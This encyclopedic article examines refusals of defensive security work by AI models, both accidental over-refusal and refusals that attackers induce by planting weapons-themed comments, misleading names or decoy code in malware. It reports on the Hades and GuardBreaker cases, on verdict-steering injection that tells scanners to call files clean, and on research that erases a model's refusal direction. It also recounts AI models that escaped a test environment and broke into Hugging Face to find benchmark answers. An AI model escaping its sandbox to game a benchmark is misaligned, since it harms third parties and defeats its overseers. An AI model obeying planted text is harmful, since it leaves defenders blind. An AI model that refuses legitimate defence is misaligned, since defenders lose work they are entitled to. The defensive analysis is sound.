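# Refusals triggered by attackers as denial of service against safety-trained defensive AI

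## Defending models and where their refusals come from

In refusal-based denial of service, an attacker causes a defending model to decline defensive work. A defending model is an AI language model that an organisation uses to protect its systems, for example to sort alerts, analyse malware or reconstruct an intrusion. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests, and the companies that host them add automatic filters for the same purpose. Malware and attack logs resemble the material these safeguards are meant to catch, so defenders sometimes run into refusals by accident. An attacker can also trigger a refusal deliberately by planting text where the model will read it. By mid-2026, security researchers had found such text in real malware.

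### A suspicious file and the model that reads it

Suppose a suspicious program arrives as an email attachment. It enters an analysis pipeline, the chain of tools, models and people through which a suspicious file or log passes. Ordinary software first identifies the file type and extracts readable text, such as a script's source or a decompiler's approximate reconstruction of a compiled program's code. The pipeline sends this text to the model, along with the analyst's question about whether the program is malicious and what it does. The model returns a verdict, usually with reasons. A person or another program then deletes the file, releases it, or escalates the case, which means passing it to someone else for a decision.

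Real pipelines vary in how much work they give the model. VirusTotal (2025), a service where people upload suspicious files, reduces each program to a short representation and has Google's Gemini model summarize it in a single call. On October 18, 2025, it processed 9,981 new programs for Apple computers this way, without using antivirus results. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* describes a longer process, in which conventional tools map the program's structure and a model then analyzes its functions, adding each finding to a "chain of evidence" that a human can audit. In both designs, the attacker wrote much of the model's input.

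Other defensive tasks also expose a model to attack material. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion into the company, which hosts AI models and datasets. The company discovered the break-in through models that triaged its security alerts, separating real signals from daily noise. To have a model reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, staff then had to submit large volumes of real attack commands and exploit payloads (code that takes advantage of a flaw). They first tried hosted models, which blocked the requests. They completed the analysis on their own machines with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and run).

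Hardening means changing a system's settings so that an attack no longer works, and a defender who wants help with it often has to describe the attack. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied prompts that student defenders wrote during a live competition. In one example, a defender asks, "how does this persistence mechanism work?" Persistence is malware's ability to survive a restart, and someone building malware would use the same words. In autonomous response, an agent detects an intrusion, analyses the malware and hardens the machine. Each step involves attack material, and no person is there to reword a question that the model has refused.

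### Three sources of refusal

A refusal is a response or a provider's block that withholds the requested work on safety grounds. It can come from the model itself, a separate filter, or a decision about the customer's account.

The model itself produces a trained refusal, because developers taught it during safety training to decline harmful requests. It can draw on the whole prompt, including the operator's instructions, the analyst's question and the text of the file. The user receives its response as ordinary prose. Campbell and colleagues sort these responses into hard refusals, which decline and offer nothing else, soft refusals, which explain or deflect, and degraded assistance, which stays general and omits anything the defender could act on. Degraded assistance is probably the hardest for software to detect, because it looks like an answer.

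A safety classifier is a separate model that inspects inputs or outputs and blocks those it scores as dangerous. It may block a request before the defending model starts to answer, or cut the answer off partway. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for programmers who use the company's Claude models, the software then receives a message with the stop reason "refusal" and a category such as "cyber". The message carries HTTP status 200, the web's code for success, so monitoring that counts only errors will miss it. Later requests also keep failing until the software removes the offending text from the conversation or starts a new one. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a milder measure used for the older GPT-5.3-Codex, in which classifiers sent suspicious traffic to a less capable model, which then answered.

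Classifiers block some harmless requests by design. Anthropic sets a "safety margin" around the content it wants to stop. It made this margin larger for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models, accepting that more harmless prompts would be blocked so that fewer harmful ones would get through. Malware analysis falls close to that margin. In October 2026, under its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic left alert triage and secure code review open to all users but warned that classifiers might interrupt malware analysis. The programme is a form of verified access, in which a provider relaxes cyber restrictions for users whose defensive role it has checked.

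OpenAI restricts accounts based on their pattern of traffic over time. Under its *Cybersecurity checks*, a customer whose suspicious activity passes a threshold can temporarily lose access to the models OpenAI rates as most capable in cybersecurity. The customer's requests to those models then return an error with the code "cyber_policy". If the customer labels its traffic by end user, OpenAI may cut off only the user responsible, after warnings and human review. Without such labels, the whole organisation may lose access. A customer who needs access back before a seven-day period ends has to contact support. In June 2026 OpenAI also told users that a high volume of risky-looking requests could bring extra checks on every request from an account, including those unrelated to security. A pipeline that submits malware all day may produce this kind of traffic, regardless of who wrote the malware.

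Removing one of these safeguards can leave another in place. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test on requests for advanced work such as developing chains of exploits and bypassing authentication. The general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with system-level safeguards on and 2.0% without them. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that OpenAI had trained further, partly to reduce refusals, completed 95.0%. Trained refusal alone was enough to stop nearly all the requests. These requests were for offensive security work, though, and the relative effect of the two safeguards may be different for a routine malware report. Hugging Face wrote only that providers' "safety guardrails" had blocked its log analysis, without specifying which safeguard was responsible.

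### The refusal direction

The best-known account of how trained refusal works inside a model dates from 2024, and later research has revised it. As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, recorded activations in 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. For a given layer and token position they took the average over each set and subtracted one from the other:

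r = mean activation (harmful) − mean activation (harmless)

The vector r is a direction in the space of activations. Each layer and position yields a candidate, and the researchers kept the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of examples. To erase the direction, they replaced every activation x with x − (r̂ · x) r̂, where r̂ is r scaled to length one. The models then answered many harmful requests that they would otherwise have refused. To strengthen the direction, they replaced x with x + r at one layer, and the models refused harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused to answer a question about the physical benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

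The yoga question was harmless, so changing the model's internal state was enough to make it refuse. But Arditi and colleagues changed that state directly, which an attacker who plants text in a file cannot do. Their experiment does not show whether text alone will put a model into the same state while it is analysing malware.

The single direction turned out to be a simplification. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They found several that control refusal independently, as well as cones of directions that all control it. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 categories of refusal and non-compliance, ranging from hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer. The directions differed,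 but steering a model along any of them had almost the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and benign prompts. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal.

A model can also refuse an instruction that it represents as harmless. Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found one direction that tracks whether an instruction is harmful and another that tracks whether the model will refuse it.

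In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) report the experiment closest to a defender's situation. They gave Llama-3.1-8B legitimate tasks on sensitive text, such as translating a question about making a toxic gas. Explaining a malicious script is similar because it also applies an innocent task to alarming content. The directions behind the model's mistaken refusals varied with the task and overlapped only partly with the general refusal direction (a cosine similarity of 0.41 at one layer, where 1 would mean that they coincide). Erasing the general direction is a poor fix because it suppressed correct refusals more than mistaken ones.

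*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examined when the refusal mechanism forms. In OLMo-3, whose developers publish its intermediate versions, moral distinctions took shape during pretraining, when a model first learns to predict text. The refusal mechanism formed largely in later training, and it responded to a narrow signal of harm, not to most of the moral content the model represents. That would help explain why an obviously legitimate purpose does not always prevent a refusal, but the finding does not hold for every model, since refusal in Llama-3.1-8B drew on broader moral content. All of this work needs access to a model's internals, so outside researchers cannot repeat it on the hosted models that many defenders use.

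### Errors, availability and related attacks

A detector produces a false positive when it flags something harmless and a false negative when it misses something harmful. In early tests on public collections of Windows drivers, Microsoft's *Project Ire* reached a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.83. This means that 98% of the files it called malicious were malicious, and that it caught 83% of the malicious files, with the other 17% being false negatives.

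A safety classifier is also a detector, but it classifies requests. A false positive is a legitimate request it blocks, and a false negative is a harmful request it lets through. In an analysis pipeline, the classifier's false positive can cause a false negative in malware detection, because malware may escape detection when a safeguard wrongly blocks the request to analyse it. This happens if the pipeline fails open, meaning that it lets an item through when its analysis did not finish. A pipeline that fails closed holds or blocks the item.

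Security practitioners traditionally want a system to have confidentiality, integrity and availability. Availability means that authorised people can use the system when they need it, and an attack on availability is called a denial of service. The familiar kind floods a website with traffic until it stops responding. A defending model that refuses a task is unavailable for that task, even though its servers are running normally. Campbell and colleagues call this "safety-induced denial-of-service", and use the phrase for cases in which no attacker set out to cause the refusal.

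Over-refusal is the refusal of a legitimate request, whether or not anyone intended it. The blocks that Hugging Face ran into count as accidental over-refusals, since the company attributed them to the attack data itself. Cisco Talos, a security research group, calls the resulting friction a "safety penalty". An induced refusal is an over-refusal that an attacker deliberately causes, and the content the attacker plants for the model to read is a refusal trigger. Researchers at the security company ESET found a refusal trigger in a script that a Russia-aligned group used against a target in Ukraine. A comment in the script contained a decoy request about building a nuclear weapon. Accidental and induced refusals may produce the same message, so a defender has to examine the file to find out whether an attacker intended the refusal.

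Refusal triggers overlap with prompt injection, in which text inside the material a model is processing changes its behaviour as if it were an instruction. Language models are vulnerable to this because they receive their operator's instructions and the material for analysis as one stream of text, with no dependable boundary between them. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) describes the danger for scanners that feed the start of a file to a model without clearly isolating it as untrusted data. The result can be refusal, confusion or a premature classification.

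Unlike a refusal trigger, verdict-steering injection aims to make the model call malicious material harmless. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* describes a setting where models audit customers' code and one script contained thousands of lines of "Notice to AI" headers in many languages. If verdict-steering succeeds, the model finishes its work and returns a wrong answer, whereas a successful refusal trigger leaves no answer. JFrog's *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* points out that a model that refuses has not come to trust the file. A trigger aimed at a safety classifier need not work as an instruction, because the classifier only scores the text. Teaching a model to ignore instructions inside files may therefore do little against such a trigger.

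An attacker can also deny service by exhausting computing resources, making the model read so much text or generate such a long answer that the pipeline runs out of time, memory or money. An induced refusal, by contrast, may need only a short comment in one file. Rate limits and spare servers, the usual protections against overload, do not prevent such refusals.

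## How often ordinary defensive work is refused

The main public measurement of refusals in everyday defensive work comes from a student competition. Campbell and colleagues at Scale AI, an AI data and evaluation company, analysed 2,390 exchanges between language models and teams at the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. By their count, the models refused 291 requests (12.2%). Nothing in the study suggests that the attackers were trying to cause these refusals, so the figure is a baseline for accidental over-refusal.

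### Requests from a live competition

Each exchange was one prompt and one answer. The researchers treated every prompt as legitimate because the students were defenders at a sanctioned event, but a model could not always tell this from the prompt. To train people for a competition try-out, one student, for example, asked for a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, a request that looks like preparation for an attack when taken out of context.

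Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the researchers chose to represent safety-focused models, refused 19.5% of requests, compared with 10.2% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 6.6% for Meta's open-weight Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Part of the gap may come from differences between the prompts each model received. The models cannot each have answered the same set once, because the total of 2,390 is not divisible by three, and the researchers do not explain how they divided the prompts.

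The researchers also sorted the prompts into eight kinds of task. They give refusal rates for five of them:

| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Hardening is preventive work, so it is surprising that it had the highest refusal rate. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, suggests a possible reason: models seemed somewhat more willing to help with damage that had already happened than with planning or prevention. He gives no figures, and he reports that the effect vanished when a prompt also contained attack vocabulary or a claim of authorisation. Another possible reason is that the category may have contained few prompts. The researchers do not state how many prompts fell into each category, and 43.8% could be 7 refusals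 out of 16 or 70 out of 160.

The zero refusal rate for log analysis is partly due to how the prompts were sorted. The researchers searched each prompt for keywords in a fixed order and assigned it to the first category that matched, with log analysis last. If a student asked a model to search a log for signs of a breach, the word "breach" put the prompt under incident response. The log-analysis category therefore held only log questions with none of the earlier categories' keywords, such as "malware", "exploit", "password" or "firewall", and these were probably the log questions least likely to be refused.

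### How the researchers recognised a refusal

The researchers counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a fixed list. Some of the phrases, such as "I'm unable to", are clear signs of refusal, but a model that correctly explains a suspicious script may well use others, such as "potentially malicious" and "could be used for". The method therefore probably overcounts refusals in malware analysis and in answers to prompts about exploits and payloads.

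To check the phrase search, three of the researchers labelled 200 answers by hand. They agreed fairly well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.80 (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce). The search flagged 50% of the answers as refusals, while the researchers, by majority vote, counted only 35%. The two methods gave the same result for 80% of the answers. These figures imply that the researchers confirmed 65 of the 100 answers the search flagged and judged 5 of the other 100 to be refusals.

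Campbell and colleagues conclude that their published rates are upper bounds. This is true of the 200 answers but may not be true of the whole collection, where the search flagged only 12.2%. If the error rates in those 200 answers applied throughout, about 190 of the 291 flagged answers would be real refusals, and the search would have missed about 105 more among the remaining 2,099. The total would still be about 12%, so the overall rate could be roughly right even though many individual labels are wrong. Comparisons between small groups of prompts are less reliable, because a few wrong labels can change them a lot.

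It is also unclear what the 12.2% includes. In the paper, the researchers say it combines hard refusals, soft refusals and degraded assistance. In his blog post, Campbell calls it the rate of "outright refusal" and writes that degraded answers would raise the total. His description fits the published phrases better, since none of them would reliably identify an answer that was merely vague. The share of requests that did not get useful help was therefore probably higher than 12.2%.

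### Words associated with attacks

The researchers listed 11 terms that attackers commonly use, including "exploit", "payload" and "shell". The models refused 30.5% of the prompts that contained at least one of these terms and 11.2% of the others, a ratio of 2.72. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance (p < 0.001).

Yet the same terms barely helped predict which prompts a model would refuse. The researchers trained several classifiers to predict refusals and scored each by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen refused prompt above a randomly chosen answered one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. A classifier that used only the presence of attack-related terms or signs of authorisation scored 0.572.

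The two results are compatible because the terms were rare. Let p be the share of prompts that contained at least one of them. The overall refusal rate is the average of the two groups' rates, weighted by their size:

0.305p + 0.112(1 − p) = 0.122

This gives p ≈ 0.05, so only about 120 of the 2,390 prompts contained any of the terms. Those prompts received about 36 of the 291 refusals, and the other 255 or so refusals were of prompts with none of the terms.

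The AUC follows from the same numbers. About 12.4% of the refused prompts contained one of the terms, compared with 3.9% of the answered prompts. For a feature that is either present or absent, the AUC is one half plus half the difference between these shares:

AUC = 0.5 + (0.124 − 0.039) / 2 ≈ 0.54

Signs of authorisation were about as rare, and adding them raises the figure only slightly, to close to the 0.572 the researchers found. Similarly, an exposure that almost triples a person's risk of a disease can cause few of the cases if few people are exposed.

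If the models had refused the 120 prompts at the ordinary rate, the total would have fallen by about 23 refusals, or 8%, so defenders who avoid such words would still meet most of the refusals. Even that estimate assumes that the words caused the extra refusals, which the study does not establish. The researchers call the two groups of prompts "semantically equivalent", but they are different prompts, written by different students for different purposes. An appendix presents a rewriting experiment as a test of attack vocabulary, but the rewriting model's instructions, printed there, were to keep that vocabulary and remove only signs of authorisation.

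The content of the whole prompt predicted refusals much better. The researchers converted each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A classifier that used only the embeddings scored 0.827. Refused prompts also tended to cluster. Models had refused an average of 32.7% of the ten prompts most similar to a refused one, compared with 12.3% of those most similar to an answered one. Some of this clustering could come from students who reworded a question after a refusal and were refused again.

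Campbell and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that models have learned a "harm-adjacent" region of meaning that includes defensive questions. This is plausible, since defenders and attackers ask about the same techniques. But every prompt in the collection came from a defender, so the researchers could not measure how close the refused prompts were to harmful ones, and they leave open what the region's boundary represents.

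### Claims of authorisation

In the competition, the models refused prompts more often when they indicated that the work was authorised (21.8%) than when they did not (11.6%). The highest refusal rate in the study, 50.0%, was for prompts that had both a sign of authorisation and an attack-related term.

| Feature of the prompt | Refused with it | Refused without it | Approximate number of prompts with it |
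|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-related term | 30.5% | 11.2% | 120 |
| Sign of authorisation | 21.8% | 11.6% | 110 to 135 |
| Sign of authorisation, where the prompt already has an attack-related term | 50.0% | 28.7% | 10 |

The prompt counts in the last column are estimates from the published percentages. The 50.0% rate appears to represent 5 refusals in about 10 prompts, so one different answer would have changed it by ten percentage points.

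The researchers used a broad list of signs, including "authorized", "our network", "competition", "blue team" (the defending side in an exercise) and "CTF" (capture the flag, a type of hacking contest). A student who mentions a hacking contest may well want help with an attack, so the prompts with these signs may have asked for riskier things than those without them.

To test whether the phrases or the tasks caused the refusals, Campbell and colleagues had a language model rewrite prompts without the signs of authorisation, then submitted them again. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, a drop of about ten refusals. This is the study's only direct test of cause, and it is weak. The researchers describe rewriting the prompts that models had refused, and if they left the answered prompts alone, the rate could not have risen. Models' answers also vary between attempts, so some refused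 prompts might have succeeded on a second try without rewriting. The researchers do not report resubmitting the prompts unchanged as a comparison.

The rewriting could also change more than the claim of authorisation. In the request for a password-testing program, it changed the purpose from training "our cyber athletes" to wanting to "enhance our skills". The model refused the original and answered the new version, but either change could have caused the different response.

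Campbell and colleagues suggest two reasons why a claim of authorisation might backfire. The claim may signal that a request is sensitive, or the model may have learned to treat such claims as a warning sign because people who try to trick models often make them. The study didn't test either explanation, but it found that defenders got no reliable benefit from describing their role to these models. The researchers expect the same problem in autonomous agents, where operators often begin by telling the agent that it is authorised to analyse threats. But the study covered only what students typed, and a model may give more weight to instructions from its operator.

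### Models released since 2024

All three models in the competition study date from 2024, and developers have since replaced them and changed the filters around them. Public evidence on the 2026 models consists mostly of individual reports and general company figures, and it includes no refusal rate for a defined set of ordinary defensive tasks.

Older benchmarks are little help in estimating how often models refuse ordinary defensive work, because none of them used requests that defenders had made during an attack. HarmBench measures how often models comply with harmful requests, so it counts every refusal as a success. OR-Bench measured over-refusal across many subjects, and CyberSecEval 2 measured false refusals on synthetic cybersecurity prompts. FORTRESS later measured both over-refusal and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards).

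A larger group of benchmarks tests whether models refuse to write malicious code. In *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, Young and Moody (2026) reviewed 13 collections of such prompts, ranging from 100 to 12,662 prompts each. They concluded that refusal rates from different collections are not comparable, because the prompts differ and so do the ways researchers label the answers. None of the 13 reported Fleiss' kappa or a similar measure of agreement between labellers. The competition study handled labeller agreement better, despite the faults of its phrase search.

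Young and Moody also describe an unpublished test of 13 models specialised in programming. The models refused almost all questions about harmful topics, such as how keyloggers (programs that secretly record what someone types) work. They were more willing to write harmful programs, and the gap between the two refusal rates ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points. Malware analysts mostly ask for explanations. If these models treat legitimate questions the same way, they may refuse analysts more readily than they refuse people who ask for malicious code.

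When Claude Fable 5's safeguards react to a request on certain sensitive subjects, the request can go to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 instead. According to AINews' *Anthropic Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic claimed at launch that more than 95% of sessions never involved such a switch. That figure is an average across all users, most of whom are not analysing malware, so switches could be far more common among security analysts without changing it much.

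Individual reports show that some ordinary work still triggers these safeguards. *Open models, open harnesses, open security*, a letter in the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a team that asked Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for a security review of its own open-source project. One stopped work early, and the other tried to hand over to a less capable model. *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) reports a refusal outside security work. Fable 5 would not proofread the programmer Simon Willison's article about an AI-driven intrusion and insisted on moving him to a weaker model. These reports are weak evidence of how often refusals happen, because people are more likely to write about a surprising refusal than about the many requests that go through.

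A refusal rate measured with one choice of settings may not apply to another. In *Sorry, I can't help with that*, Cisco Talos tested 66 combinations of model and reasoning effort (how much work a model does before it answers) on security operations. Higher effort settings reportedly sometimes produced weaker or blocked responses. The group recommends that defenders run representative cases several times with their own prompts and tools, and record how often they get a usable answer.

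### The Hugging Face investigation

A refusal rate does not measure how much refusals hinder a defender. Campbell and colleagues planned to compare each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but they report no result. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face is the best-documented case of refusals interrupting a real investigation.

The intruder was a system of AI agents working without human direction. It got in through malicious datasets that exploited flaws in Hugging Face's data-processing software, then used stolen credentials to move between internal systems. Hugging Face published a technical account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. According to noze's summary, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the first recorded action was on 9 July and the last was on 13 July, after the security team had cut off network access.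 Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions, 7,677 of them from 11 July.

Hugging Face's alert-triage models picked up signs of the intrusion, but according to noze, the company was slow to connect them because the alerts had too low a priority during the attack. Refusals played no part in that delay.

The refusals came when staff asked hosted models to help work out from Hugging Face's logs which credentials the intruder had touched and which of its actions had caused real damage. In the competition study, models refused none of the prompts classed as log analysis. Hugging Face's logs were full of working attack material, so the task's label did not reliably predict whether a model would do it.

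Staff instead used GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. They ran a quantised version, which stores the model's parameters at lower precision to save memory. Much of the work was decoding, because the intruder had split up, scrambled and compressed its traffic. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and staff recovered the rest by working through the encoding with GLM-5.2. According to noze, Hugging Face complained that the hosted models' safeguards had treated reverse-engineering an exploit the same as launching one.

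Nobody had set out to cause these refusals. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruders were two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model. It had been testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had reduced their tendency to refuse and switched off the classifiers it uses in its products. The models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the benchmark's solutions. In its later technical report, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to the research model.

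OpenAI did not connect its models with the intrusion until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face's first disclosure, so Hugging Face began its investigation without knowing who the intruder was. The logs contained attack commands because the agents had used them to break in. No published account suggests that the agents meant to obstruct an investigation.

The accounts differ on which models refused. Hugging Face named none in its first disclosure. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) described a single unnamed American model, and Willison guessed that the company had tried models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. After the technical account appeared, noze and the newsletter article *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identified the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The security newsletter tl;dr sec noted that nobody had mentioned an OpenAI model refusing.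 Hugging Face's first disclosure refers to "providers", so the company may have tried other providers that it has not named.

It is also unclear whether the models themselves refused or a separate filter blocked the requests. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, a version that Anthropic restricts. Towards AI's *Claude Fable 5 Arrived, Then the US Government Took It Offline* describes the classifiers and fallbacks that Anthropic added to Fable for subjects such as cybersecurity, so a classifier is a likely cause of Fable's refusals. Opus may have refused for the same reason or because of its safety training. A defender may be able to get a model to answer by rewording a question or explaining its purpose, but this may have no effect on a filter that reacts to the attack commands in the log.

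Refusals were only one of the investigators' difficulties. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), summarised it for the security training organisation SANS. The agents had left monologues and pieces of benchmark code throughout the systems, and the responders could not distinguish some of this code from real rootkits (malware that hides an intruder's presence). They rebuilt about a third of the company's infrastructure from clean copies. Lee nevertheless expects security chiefs to recognise the refusals before any other part of the incident.

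It is uncertain how long the refusals delayed the response. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* (2026) reports that switching to GLM-5.2 caused a delay but does not give its length. Hugging Face emphasises that its analysis took hours when such work would usually take days. The two statements are compatible because Hugging Face was comparing its analysis with the usual pace of such work, while Talos was describing the time lost when the first models refused. A hosted model that had accepted the logs at once might have been faster still.

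Hugging Face wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". By then it had already reconstructed the timeline, so the failed attempt and the switch also took place within those few days. The refusals may have delayed the reconstruction by no more than hours. If the attempt came after staff had cut off the intruder on 13 July, this delay gave the intruder no further access through that route, but it may have postponed the discovery of which stolen credentials still worked.

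Hugging Face was also unusually well placed to recover because, as Cisco Talos notes, its business is hosting open-weight models and it had the expertise to change models at short notice. An organisation without suitable hardware or staff could lose much more time, since its analysts would have to do the refused work by hand.

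## Refusal triggers planted in malware

In June 2026, attackers published malicious Python packages in which a credential-stealing file began with a long comment about biological and nuclear weapons. The comment had no effect when the file ran. In August, ESET found a much shorter comment of the same kind in a script that a Russia-aligned group had used in Ukraine. There is good evidence that the attackers in both cases wanted a model to refuse, whereas nobody planned the refusals that Hugging Face ran into. There is very little evidence that a model did refuse in either case.

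### How the attack works

The attacker needs no access to the defending model. They cannot see the operator's instructions or the model's answers, and may not know whether the target uses a model at all. They control only material the defender has to read, such as a script, a software package or a log entry. The attack has four steps, all of which must succeed.

First, the attacker adds text that doesn't change what the program does. In a script, the easiest place is a comment, a note that the computer skips. Compilers discard comments, so the author of a compiled program has to store the text as data. The attacker can also use variable names. Clive Robinson, a commenter on Schneier's article, pointed out that a model reads these names as text, whereas the computer treats them only as labels.

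Next, the pipeline has to pass this content to a model. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, a Cisco Talos survey, contrasts this with older evasion methods, such as encrypting a program or making it check whether it is running in a debugger, which work against tools that examine the program itself. Text meant for a model has to stay readable, so Fetterman concludes that defenders can always detect it. Detection is easy when attackers copy a known comment, but harder when the trigger is a function name or code that resembles the rest of the malware.

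A safeguard then has to react to the trigger. A language model takes in its whole input before it starts to answer, so it doesn't stop reading at the trigger, as some accounts of these attacks describe. If the file fits into one request, the model receives the malicious code too, but the user gets a refusal instead of a report. The trigger's position matters more when a file is too long to submit whole, because a pipeline that sends only the beginning may give the model the trigger and none of the malicious code.

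Finally, the refusal has to benefit the attacker. It does so most directly if the pipeline lets the file through. Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* warns of a blind spot in any pipeline that treats "refused to analyze" as "clean". If the pipeline instead escalates the file to a person, the attacker may still gain some time while it waits for review, and ESET expects attackers to exploit that delay. But the trigger could also backfire, because harmless scripts seldom contain requests for weapons, and an analyst who sees one will probably look more closely.

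An attacker can test a file on public models beforehand, but usually not on the target's own pipeline. Adding a refusal trigger takes only a few lines of text, so it may be worth trying even if it rarely works.

### Kinds of trigger

The simplest trigger is text on a subject that almost every provider restricts, such as weapons of mass destruction. A safety classifier may block the request even though the text is only a comment in a program. If the classifier lets the request through, the model may still refuse because of its training. Verified access may not help the defender, because the trigger has nothing to do with cybersecurity.

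Function names that suggest prohibited activity can serve the same purpose. *Why Is This Fingerprinting Script Creating Bioweapons?* (veritas, 2026) describes a script that identifies a website's visitors by small differences in how their browsers draw an image. veritas, who takes such scripts apart as a hobby, found it after crawling 10,000 popular websites. Much of the script was ordinary scrambled code, but one function's name referred to calculating a lethal dose of poison for a water supply. The script may not have been malware, since websites commonly use fingerprinting. Its author may have wanted to stop people from using a model to unscramble the code.

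Misleading names would still reach the model if a pipeline removed comments first. They suit languages such as JavaScript, which developers distribute as source code, because compiling a program usually discards most of its names. A classifier could react to misleading names, and so could the model, which has to interpret names to explain what code does.

An attacker could also add decoy code that never runs but looks like an attack. This code would fall under the cybersecurity safeguards in both the classifier and the model's training. Enough of it might also count towards the traffic thresholds at which OpenAI restricts an account. Decoy code would be hard to identify as a trigger because malware already contains real attack code. The commands in Hugging Face's logs caused refusals without any decoy.

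An attacker could also make the file look like part of an unfinished malware project, so that an analyst's question about how it survives a restart looks like a developer's request for help. This would mainly cause trained refusals, because the model interprets the question and the file together. A classifier that scores the whole exchange could make the same mistake. Neither this method nor decoy code appears in the two documented cases, which both use text about weapons.

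### The Hades packages

The June packages belong to a series of attacks named after Shai-Hulud, a worm that steals software developers' credentials and, in some versions, uses them to publish infected copies of the developers' own packages. The attackers put these packages on PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers install software. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* reported a total of 60 malicious PyPI files in the campaign, 37 of which the company had found over the preceding weekend. Some were altered versions of real scientific packages. Others had names that a programmer might type by mistake, such as "rsquests" for the popular package "requests".

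Writing for the security company Endor Labs, Raj (2026) examined six of the scientific packages in *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens*. An attacker had used stolen publishing tokens to upload all six within a minute on 8 June. The packages' users include university research groups and biotechnology companies, which often have access to clinical data and shared computing clusters.

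The trigger was in a JavaScript file of about 5.4 million bytes. The first 99 lines were a comment that imitated a secret briefing, claimed to suspend the model's safety rules and requested instructions for making biological and nuclear weapons. The attacker only needed the model to refuse. All the working code was on line 101. Many models cannot read a file this long at once, so a scanner might well submit only the beginning.

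Line 101 unpacked a program that searched the victim's computer for credentials to cloud services, code repositories, password managers and AI coding tools. The worm could then use stolen tokens to infect more packages. It had other protections against discovery. In the six scientific packages, a compiled component launched the JavaScript, so a reviewer who read only the Python source would have seen nothing wrong. The program also looked for well-known security products before it began to steal anything.

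Security companies disagree about the comment's purpose. Socket, like Raj, describes text likely to trigger safety refusals. StepSecurity, which protects automated software build systems, describes what would be verdict-steering injection: text at the top of a file with the same name that told models to ignore the code below, classify the package as clean and write a reassuring report. Zscaler follows StepSecurity's account and mentions refusal as another way a scanner could fail.

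The companies may have looked at different files. Zscaler lists two versions of the JavaScript file, and the companies describe different ways of launching it. Yet Raj and StepSecurity both name the same release, version 0.8.101 of ensmallen. A release can include separate files for different types of computer, which might account for the difference. One comment may also have had both purposes, since Raj printed only a short extract from the 99 lines. That extract consists of the false claim about safety rules and the requests about weapons, so the evidence for a refusal trigger is stronger than the companies' disagreement might suggest.

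It is less clear who added the comment. Raj attributes the packages to TeamPCP, the group that Zscaler links to the earlier attacks. But Zscaler reports that TeamPCP had published the worm's complete source code on 12 May, so other attackers could have adapted it by June.

### GuardBreaker

ESET gave the name GuardBreaker to the technique it found in Ukraine. The group UAC-0099 used it in a VBScript file, a type of script that Windows can run directly, in the early stages of an attack. The script was designed to download and install MATCHBOIL, a program that only this group uses and that fetches further malware. The comment in the script contained a short request for help with building a nuclear weapon, whereas the Hades comment was 99 lines long.

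According to Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*, UAC-0099 usually targets the transport and energy sectors. Researchers had previously seen it break into organisations and pass selected targets to Sandworm, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence. The Hades attackers spread their packages to anyone who might install them, whereas UAC-0099 used its trigger against a particular target. ESET concludes that the group thought this target might use AI in its defences, but does not report that the target did.

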